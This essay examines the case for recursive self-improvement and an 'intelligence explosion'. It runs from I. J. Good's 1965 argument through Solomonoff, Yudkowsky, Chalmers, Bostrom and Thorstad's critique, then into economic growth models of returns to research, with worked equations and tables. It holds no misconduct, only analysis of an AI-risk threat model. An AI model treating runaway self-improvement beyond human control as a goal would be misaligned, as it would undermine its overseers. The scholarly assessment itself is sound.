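# Evidence for recursive self-improvement from outside the AI risk literature

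## Good's 1965 argument and what would count as outside evidence

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a successor that is better at producing the next one, over several rounds. If each round makes the next one easier or quicker, AI progress could speed up without more human researchers. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965 and called the runaway growth he expected an "intelligence explosion". The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit its spread to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who extended Good's argument in the 2000s.

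Much of the discussion since then has taken place in the AI risk literature, meaning writing that aims to assess or reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad object that this literature has mostly asserted the intelligence explosion rather than supported it. But the claim depends on things that people in other fields measure for their own reasons, such as how much work a better tool saves and how quickly a technology runs out of easy improvements. Outside evidence is evidence of this sort, whose data or methods were produced for a purpose other than assessing AI risk.

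### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, as Nick Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* (2014). By 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computing for *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

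Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, makes the argument in three sentences. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He notes that designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concludes directly that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

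The premise about design is nearly true by definition. But Good compares the machine with any one person, and it takes a whole industry, with its laboratories and accumulated know-how, to design a computer. A machine could outthink every individual engineer and still be less capable than the thousands of people who built it combined. It could then help design the next machine but couldn't do so alone. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, but this is a further assumption.

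The larger problem is that Good says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but doesn't estimate how large each successive improvement would be or how long it would take. At this point he cites three works, all his own: a 1951 book review, a 1959 lecture and a 1962 essay.

Neither the lecture nor the essay supplies the missing step. In his IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good supposes that engineers have designed a good enough machine at a cost of, say, $100 million. They can then set it to designing a better one, and an explosion "will clearly occur". He adds that a mechanical brain will probably be of little use until it is near some critical size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. In his essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagines educating a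 machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it for a larger and far more economical design. He already uses the word "unquestionably" there, to describe the prospect of an "explosive development in science".

Good comes closest to evidence in a few guesses about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, it was "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. In the 1962 essay, he guesses that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. If true, these guesses would help his case a good deal, because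 they imply that modest extra effort around the human level produces enormous gains. But he measured nothing to support them. His figures for the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of electronic components bear on whether anyone could build the first machine, but not on what would happen after that.

Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not, and he mentioned in a note that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation. An editor of the volume added in brackets that certain scientific problems might be hard enough to hold up even an excellent machine for a very long time. This is an early version of an objection economists now describe as diminishing returns.

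His forecasts changed over time. In the IBM lecture he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1988. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, but nobody built one in that time. He was more accurate about the design, expecting a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability that learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement. He described his conclusions as primarily opinions, "as they must be" in a paper on such a subject at that date.

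The 1965 paper is mainly about how brains store memories and meanings. Good adapted his theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a concept corresponds to a large assembly of neurons firing together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active for a while after the whole assembly has stopped, and suggested that the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies it leaves active. The chapter on cell assemblies takes up about twenty pages, while the discussion of ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up four. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

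### Engelbart and Solomonoff

Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He had said in 1959 that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, but risk was not his main subject. Other people reached related ideas with even less concern for danger.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, drew up a plan in 1962 for computer tools that would help people solve complex problems. The Stanford Research Institute and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research jointly funded the study, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether most other complex solutions do. Another reason was that the researchers would themselves be programming, so any tool they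 built for programmers would also help them build the next tool faster. He called this the regenerative feature of the plan.

Engelbart proposed setting up groups of four to six people whose job would be to get better at that same job. They would know they were succeeding if they became obviously quicker at writing a program to a given specification, or at understanding and repairing an existing one. If no gains were obvious after about a year, it would be time for more careful scientific methods. This is self-improvement carried out by people, and Engelbart did not predict that it would run away. Unlike Good, he treated the gain as a hypothesis to test.

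Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, went further and wrote equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wanted to help society make better use of the very rapid technological growth he expected. He distinguished a machine with about the problem-solving capacity of one human from a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community, and estimated that perhaps ten years would separate them, an interval that Good's definition leaves out.

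His model has two moving parts. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. With spending on AI computers at a constant rate *R*, the model is:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In words, the community grows as fast as money can buy new artificial members, and computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size doubles computing power per dollar every four years, as he took it to have been doing. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives *R x* in terms of *c*, and therefore:

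dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, doubling the community once it is large roughly quadruples the speed at which it grows, and *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff estimated that this would take about 4.6 years for *R* = 1, 11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01. His main scenario was the middle case, in which ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million about forty years after he wrote, and somebody would spend $10 million a year on them.

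Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and estimated instead that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within those eleven years. The weak point is the second equation, which assumes that a researcher contributes the same percentage improvement however far computing has already advanced, so ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff saw that his result needed computing costs to keep falling exponentially, and wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He also reported two attempts at self-improvement. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat had not got his program Eurisko to devise good problem-solving rules for itself, though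 he was optimistic and still working on it.

### The size of successive gains

Good's argument does not establish how large the gains would be from one machine to the next. If a machine with a capability of 100 on some scale designs a successor that scores 110, the long-run outcome depends on the size of the later gains.

| Rule for the gains after the first | Capability after ten redesigns | Eventual ceiling |
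|---|---|---|
| Each gain is half the previous one | 120 (just under) | 120 |
| Each gain is nine tenths of the previous one | 165 | 200 |
| Gains of 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on | 129 | none |
| Each gain is 10 points | 200 | none |
| Each gain is 10% of the current level | 259 | none |

In the top row the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20, twice the first gain. Every machine in the sequence designs a better one, which Good takes to be enough for an explosion, but no explosion follows. Whether one occurs also depends on how large the successive gains are.

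Shrinking gains do not prove the sceptic right either. If each gain is a fraction *q* of the previous one, the total gain is the first gain divided by (1 − *q*). With *q* at 0.99, the ceiling in this example is 1,100, eleven times the starting level, and a rise of that size could change the world even if progress then stopped. In the middle row the gains shrink but there is no ceiling, though progress is so slow that a thousand redesigns bring the machine only to about 175. A short record can also mislead, because after ten rounds the sequence that will stop at 200 is well ahead of the middle row, which will eventually pass it.

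The outcome also depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. Equal gains of 10 points would then carry capability past any level in that time. The sequence in the top row would still stop at 120, but it would get there sooner.

Another difficulty is that the scale has no natural unit. If a machine halves its error rate with every redesign, its gains shrink towards zero when measured in correct answers but stay constant when measured in halvings of the error rate. Both scales are valid. Recursive self-improvement depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next machine, and a test score may not track that.

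### Terms for describing the process

Economists deal with part of this problem by working in percentages. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory hires one percent more researchers, changes nothing else and makes discoveries half a percent faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5. Economists use such numbers in growth models to work out whether a process speeds up or fades.

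Cunningham and colleagues give definitions that help distinguish several other terms. In a feedback loop, today's output becomes an input to tomorrow's production. Engelbart's programmers were meant to form one, and most technologies arguably do too, since people use steel tools to make steel and computers to design computers. Evidence that AI takes part in its own development therefore shows little unless it also shows how strong the loop is.

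Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition. It requires AI progress to keep getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. If a company's models improve by 10% one year, 12% the next and 15% the year after with the same staff and chips, its progress is accelerating in this sense. If the company doubled its staff every year to get those figures, the acceleration may be due only to the hiring. Steady growth of 10% a year would not qualify, even though the absolute gains would keep rising. The condition can also hold for a while and then fail when some input becomes a bottleneck.

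In growth models, such as Solomonoff's equations, an intelligence explosion means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. Good meant something looser, and explained in a note to the 1962 essay that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. Progress could be explosive in his sense and still level off, so evidence that capability won't reach infinity is not necessarily evidence against Good's argument.

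"Recursive self-improvement" is the loosest of these terms. Some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, others only to one that has fully automated the process, and others use it to mean acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by studying self-sustaining acceleration instead. They cite Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for such acceleration, and reply that an explosion may not follow if returns diminish or the feedback loop hits a bottleneck.

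Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, prefers a stricter definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue along a sequence of systems. If every redesign takes the same amount of work, the machines in the top row of the table fail this test from the second round on, although each is better than the last. Sunehag also points out that advances can come faster even while each comparable one takes more work, because society adds more people, machines and shared knowledge. A rising curve of AI capability could have the same cause, so it cannot establish recursive self-improvement without some account of the inputs.

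### Where the evidence comes from

It matters who produced a piece of evidence and why, especially now that so much research on this question comes from people with a stake in AI.

Some outside evidence comes from research that did not set out to test Good's claim. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors measured how much research effort it takes to keep improving technologies in fields ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. There is no reason to suspect that their data on crop yields were tuned to make an intelligence explosion look likely or unlikely. But better crops do not carry out agricultural research, as better AI might carry out AI research, so someone still has to argue that the findings apply to AI.

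Researchers in other disciplines have also set out to test the claim. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked under what conditions automation by AI could produce accelerating or explosive economic growth. Their question bears directly on the claim, and their work is held to the standards of economics. But a model like theirs only identifies those conditions, and measurements are needed to determine whether the world meets them.

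Some work by AI companies or risk researchers borrows outside methods. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows how hard it has become to separate outside work from risk research. It starts from a standard model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and most of its authors work at universities, including Stanford, MIT and Yale. But its lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and METR also gave financial support. Similarly, Sunehag builds on algorithmic information theory, an established branch of mathematics, but works for a company that develops frontier AI. Because of these ties, agreement between such a paper and the AI risk literature is weaker confirmation than agreement from people who had never heard of the idea. The ties don't make the reasoning wrong, and anyone can check a derivation.

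Leaving this work out would still be a mistake, because AI companies hold the most direct data. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how quickly the laboratories are reducing the computation needed to train a model to a given level (algorithmic efficiency), how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI now produces. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from published models and surveys, but for the rest they depend on what the companies choose to release.

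## How AI risk writers have supported the claim, and the charge that it is asserted

Good did not estimate how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Writers on AI risk revived his argument from the 1990s on, and several of them tried to fill this gap. The useful questions are what each text adds about the size of the gains and where its author got it.

### Yudkowsky's early essays

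In a 1996 online essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers themselves run on computers, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The essay started from a real trend in hardware, but it assumed, as Solomonoff had, that chips would get no harder to improve. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes the essay and notes that Yudkowsky later marked it obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends.

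By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing more as an advocate. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes him as saying that the "Interim Meaning of Life" is to reach the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion, as fast as possible. That is a reason to want an intelligence explosion, but it has no bearing on whether one will happen.

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson compared self-improving AI to earlier economic accelerations, such as the invention of agriculture. Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of life and the emergence of human intelligence, each of which he thought had changed how fast complex order could appear. Both men used outside history, but each picked the history that suited his view. Yudkowsky later called this problem "reference class tennis" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). That paper cites his 2008 book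 chapter on AI and global risk for the problem of giving AI safe goals rather than for the growth argument.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers wanted to state the argument precisely enough that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will probably arrive within centuries and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow within decades.

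The step from AI+ to AI++ carries Good's argument. Let *G* be a measure of intelligence, and let δ be the ratio between the first AI+ and its creator. Chalmers needs every later machine to manage at least the same ratio:

G(next machine) ≥ δ × G(current machine)

If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer (δ = 1.1), 49 generations produce more than a hundredfold gain. This requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In economists' terms, the elasticity of design capacity with respect to intelligence must be at least one. Chalmers allows that the thesis might fail, for instance if each generation's percentage gain were half the previous one.

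He calls diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but spends only a few lines answering it. If anything, he thinks, a 10% gain in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs that produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. He cites no data from any field to support this answer. The outside work he cites, on brain emulation and on general intelligence in psychology, concerns other steps of the argument.

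Chalmers makes a further assumption by qualifying every premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". Defeaters include wars, a decision to stop, and shortages of resources. Someone who thinks a lack of chips or energy would slow the process is therefore not contradicting him, because he has already set that possibility aside.

The journal that published the article later ran 26 commentaries on it. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He admitted he had no knockdown argument. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing one. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. The parody has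 the same form as Good's argument, but nobody believes its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that proportionality may well fail for teaching, perhaps because human brains have limited capacity. A defender of Good has to show that it doesn't also fail for AI design.

### Yudkowsky's open problem

Yudkowsky took up the neglected premise the following year in a paper published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself.

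Yudkowsky illustrates recursive self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. It dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes. Yudkowsky sketches three futures by analogy: an "intelligence fizzle" with *k* below 1, a gradual speeding up of the economy with *k* slightly above 1, and an explosion with *k* far above 1 and fast reinvestment. He says that uranium is only an illustration and proves nothing about minds.

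The paper contains far more outside evidence than Good's or Chalmers's. Exponentially more computing power produces only steady gains in a chess program's playing strength. But better algorithms had given the program Rybka a rating about 500 points above that of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, with about a fifth of the computing power. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but its chips had improved even faster. Yudkowsky argues that these curves describe different processes and that a good model of self-improvement would have to fit all of them, so he does not pick one as the right precedent.

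His own confidence comes mainly from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He infers that steady selection kept producing substantial gains, and that a mind able to use its growing intelligence to increase that intelligence further should improve faster and faster.

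The facts, which anthropologists gathered for their own purposes, count against the idea that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware. They are much weaker evidence of an explosion. Nobody has a scale for the cognitive gain between those species, and Yudkowsky concedes that the point is "hard to quantify". Three species are also very few data points. The inference also requires that better software get harder to engineer in roughly the way that better brains got harder to evolve, and Yudkowsky says these difficulty curves almost certainly differ.

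Yudkowsky titled his closing section "An Open Problem". He quoted Anders Sandberg, who surveyed models of technological acceleration in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Yudkowsky proposed writing down each side's growth curves, checking them against history and discarding those that failed. He expected early attempts to return the answer "Dunno". He already gave a rapid explosion a high probability on informal grounds, but he distinguished this opinion from what anyone had shown.

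### Bostrom's ratio and the 18-month doubling

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compressed the question into one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The equation divides effort by difficulty, so the result depends on how the two quantities change.

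Bostrom supposes that once AI does much of the design work, optimization power (the effort applied to improving the system) rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays constant, intelligence grows only exponentially. He gets growth that reaches infinity at a finite date by also supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling the system's intelligence halves the effort needed to add one more unit.

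Bostrom bases this assumption on an 18-month doubling time. If human designers working with roughly constant effort double a system's capacity every 18 months, the same effort adds one unit in the first period, two in the second and four in the third, so a unit must be getting easier to add in exact proportion to the system's capacity. Bostrom says this rate would roughly match Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

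Those figures come out if the human designers keep up their effort and the AI begins by matching it. Let *I* be intelligence, starting at 1, *R* recalcitrance, also starting at 1, and *t* time in months:

dI/dt = a(1 + I)/R, where a = (ln 2)/18

Changing only the assumption about *R* gives very different results, although all three cases start at the same speed.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
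|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom's case) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The cases would be hard to tell apart during the first doubling, but the times they take to reach a thousandfold increase differ by centuries. The only measurement Bostrom gives for choosing between them is the rough match with Moore's law.

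### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In a critique published in *Philosophical Studies*, the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the assumption that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the average person's.

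Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that accelerating growth on this scale is rare, so the claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. Fast growth also tends to level off. A well-known 1960 model implied an infinite human population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. It is fair to ask for strong evidence, but how much depends on the claim, because a thousandfold rise in intelligence is a much bolder forecast than a tenfold one. Growth can also be sustained in Thorstad's sense without lasting long in calendar time, since a process with very short design cycles could get through many of them in days.

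Thorstad then compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. People catch the easiest fish first, and he cites findings on drugs, crops and chips to show that ideas likewise get harder to find. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too. That seems right, but recursive self-improvement would also increase the amount of research effort. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, and we can't tell that from the fishing analogy. Thorstad notes that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, whom he counts among those arguing for the singularity hypothesis, already include diminishing returns in their models.

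Thorstad next argues that even one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. If nine tenths of a program's running time were eliminated and the rest could not be reduced, the program would run only ten times faster. But this arithmetic implies only a limit on the speedup, and the limit depends on how large the irreducible part is. Yudkowsky had pointed out that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around an obstacle. Thorstad can reply that some steps, such as mining materials and building chip factories, take time however clever the planner is.

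Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers and Yudkowsky agree that physics sets limits but doubt that the human brain is anywhere near them. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. If the limits are that far away, there is room for a great deal of growth. Thorstad's practical point is better, because getting around each limit takes time and money even where it is possible.

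Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. This is real outside evidence, but part of the result comes from the choice of scale. In Elo, the rating system for chess and Go, each gain of a given number of points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument for the opposing view faces the same difficulty, since it will fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence. Neither Thorstad nor the writers he criticises offer a measure of how much a gain in capability helps with AI research.

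### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad is most persuasive when he discusses particular texts. He points out that Chalmers's Turing example comes from a single point in the history of computing, its very beginning, when easy discoveries were most plentiful. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, Thorstad argues, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers. Both objections seem correct, and they remove the only example Chalmers gave for the proportionality thesis.

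Bostrom also gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts that three of them (refinements to an emulated brain, larger bodies of training data and better hardware) would bring improvements, but sees no sign that these would be large or lasting enough. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI's general reasoning might at some point take over the work of improving it. Thorstad says these two restate the hope they are supposed to support. But he assesses the proposals separately, and several modest improvements could add up.

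Thorstad makes two objections to the 18-month doubling. First, Moore's law describes the number of transistors, not intelligence. The number on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Second, the effort was not constant. Economists found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that Bostrom's model would therefore not yield even exponential growth.

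The objection about effort is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more *unit* of improvement, while the eighteenfold figure is the effort needed for one more *doubling*. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period, and so did the number added each year. Since effort rose only eighteenfold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. That is a somewhat slower fall than Bostrom assumes, but his equation would still go to infinity if intelligence rose in step with transistor counts. If his case fails, it is because there is little reason to think that intelligence does so.

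### Replies that defend a weaker claim

Thorstad's defenders and critics often discuss different amounts of growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI models' abilities enough to matter for safety.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson take a similar line. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. They also support the strong version with empirical evidence and a mathematical model. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, and has long argued that fast AI progress is plausible, so this is a reply from within the debate rather than outside confirmation. Falling back on the weak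 version also concedes part of the original claim, because Good and Bostrom meant machines that far exceed human intelligence.

AI could matter a great deal even without extreme growth in intelligence, by supplying more researchers. Suppose returns decline very steeply, so that each doubling of some capability takes ten times as much research as the one before. If AI multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold, the new workforce could complete three doublings and most of a fourth in the time the old one needed for the first. The first three would take 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 units of work, leaving 889 of the 1,000 units that the fourth requires. Progress would then slow again unless the workforce kept growing. The example involves no infinite growth and doesn't require any AI researcher to be more intelligent than a good human one.

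The example assumes that a thousand copies of an AI researcher do a thousand times the work of one. When Kirk-Giannini shared the draft on an online forum, a reader objected that copies of one system would all have the same ideas and blind spots, while each human researcher brings a different background. Kirk-Giannini replied by describing a talented engineer called Ava, arguing that a company hiring more people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can learn something new. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would suffer from groupthink. Neither had data on how research output changes with the number of copies. The thousand-copy example also leaves out experimental compute, which the copies would have to share.

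### What the "self" refers to

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a related objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in the online magazine *Tech Policy Press*. He asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. AI models have recently improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, because developers train them on such tasks. He argues that this does not mean they are getting better at everything else AI research requires, such as choosing a question or recognising that an approach has failed. He cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering side of research but persisted with approaches that were plainly not working.

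On this account, each loop improves whatever its automatic check measures, and the "self" is only that part of the system. Salvaggio expects a closed loop of identical agents to converge on the same few ideas, which he compares to a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker.

Chalmers had anticipated part of this worry. He allowed that programming ability might improve itself without improving other abilities, and called this a correlation obstacle. Salvaggio's version is more concrete because he can point to how developers train current models. But the microphone comparison applies only to a loop that takes in nothing from outside. A company that runs experiments, gathers new data and employs people to choose among the results has no such loop. Good's argument required only that a machine design a better one, not that it alter itself, and Yudkowsky counted even earning money to rent more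 computers as a form of self-improvement. If the "self" is the whole company, including its staff and machines, repetition is less of a danger, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to the AI.

### Three separate charges

The complaint that AI risk writers merely assert an intelligence explosion can mean that the claim is false, that nobody has given good reasons for it, or that its supporters cite only one another. These charges need separate answers because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on how well its supporters have argued for it or sourced it.

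Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is false as well as weakly supported. He called its growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the abstract of the published article. He still says in the article that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his five reasons do not show that it is false. Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits would all slow progress, but Thorstad does not measure whether they would outweigh the extra research effort that AI could supply. He says that his reasons leave the hypothesis physically possible and serve to place a burden of argument on its advocates.

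The texts bear out the charge that the claim, at least in its strong form, lacks support. On the size of successive gains, Good gave no measurements, Chalmers had only one remark about Turing, and Bostrom made a supposition and compared it with Moore's law. Yudkowsky offered much more but still called the question open.

The charge that supporters cite only one another is mostly wrong. It fits Good's 1965 paper, which cites only his own work at the decisive step. But the reference list of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes a study of Neanderthal brain size at birth, official American statistics on science and an article questioning Moore's law. It also lists seven works by Yudkowsky and seven by Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate. Chalmers answered philosophers, computer scientists, an economist and a physicist, about seven of whom rejected the idea outright. The outside evidence these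 writers used was mostly about brains, chips and chess, and they had to rely on their own judgement to infer the returns on AI research from it.

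## Growth theory: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Economists had their own reason to study the step that Good left out. Output per worker keeps rising in rich countries largely because people keep finding better ways to do things, so a theory of growth has to describe how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones.

### Ideas as a product and an input

The modern theory begins with Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Romer started from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Once engineers have designed a disk drive, ten factories can use the design as easily as one. Their company can patent the drive, but it can't stop other inventors from learning from the patent. Research therefore produces both designs to sell and knowledge that later researchers can build on.

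In Romer's equation, *A* is the stock of designs, *H* is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is a constant:

dA/dt = δ · H · A

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that technology grows at the rate δ*H*, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year forever. Solomonoff had made the same assumption about computing costs five years earlier. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

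He also contrasted designs with skills. A skill such as addition belongs to a particular person, who can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A trained AI model doesn't fit this division, because a company can copy its skills like a design, although each copy still needs chips to run on. Most later work on AI and growth follows from this ability to copy skills.

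Charles Jones objected to Romer's prediction that more researchers would mean faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts it, since research had expanded without a matching rise in growth. He modified the equation to fit. In the notation used for AI, with *R* for research effort (people, AI labour and computing power for experiments), it is:

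dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster technology advances when more research happens at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.8, it makes progress only about 1.74 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances, an effect called "fishing out". In Romer's model, β is 0. If β is 0.5, a given effort produces about 71% as much percentage growth after technology has doubled, and if β is 1, it produces half as much. When β is between 0 and 1, better technology can still help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant for a given effort.

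When λ is 1, the three cases in the earlier table on Bostrom's recalcitrance correspond to β values of 0, 1 and 2. Jones's equation separates the crowding of researchers from the difficulty of the problems, which Bostrom's ratio combines.

### Returns to research

Dividing Jones's equation by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

For this rate to stay constant, the first factor has to rise exactly as fast as the second falls. The first rises at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the second falls at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives:

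λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

r = growth of A / growth of R = λ/β

The ratio *r* measures the returns to research. If effort grows by 5% a year and *r* is 0.8, technology growth settles at 4% a year. The ratio is useful for AI because researchers can estimate it from two growth rates without measuring λ and β separately. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes *r* more simply as the number of times output doubles when the total research input to date doubles.

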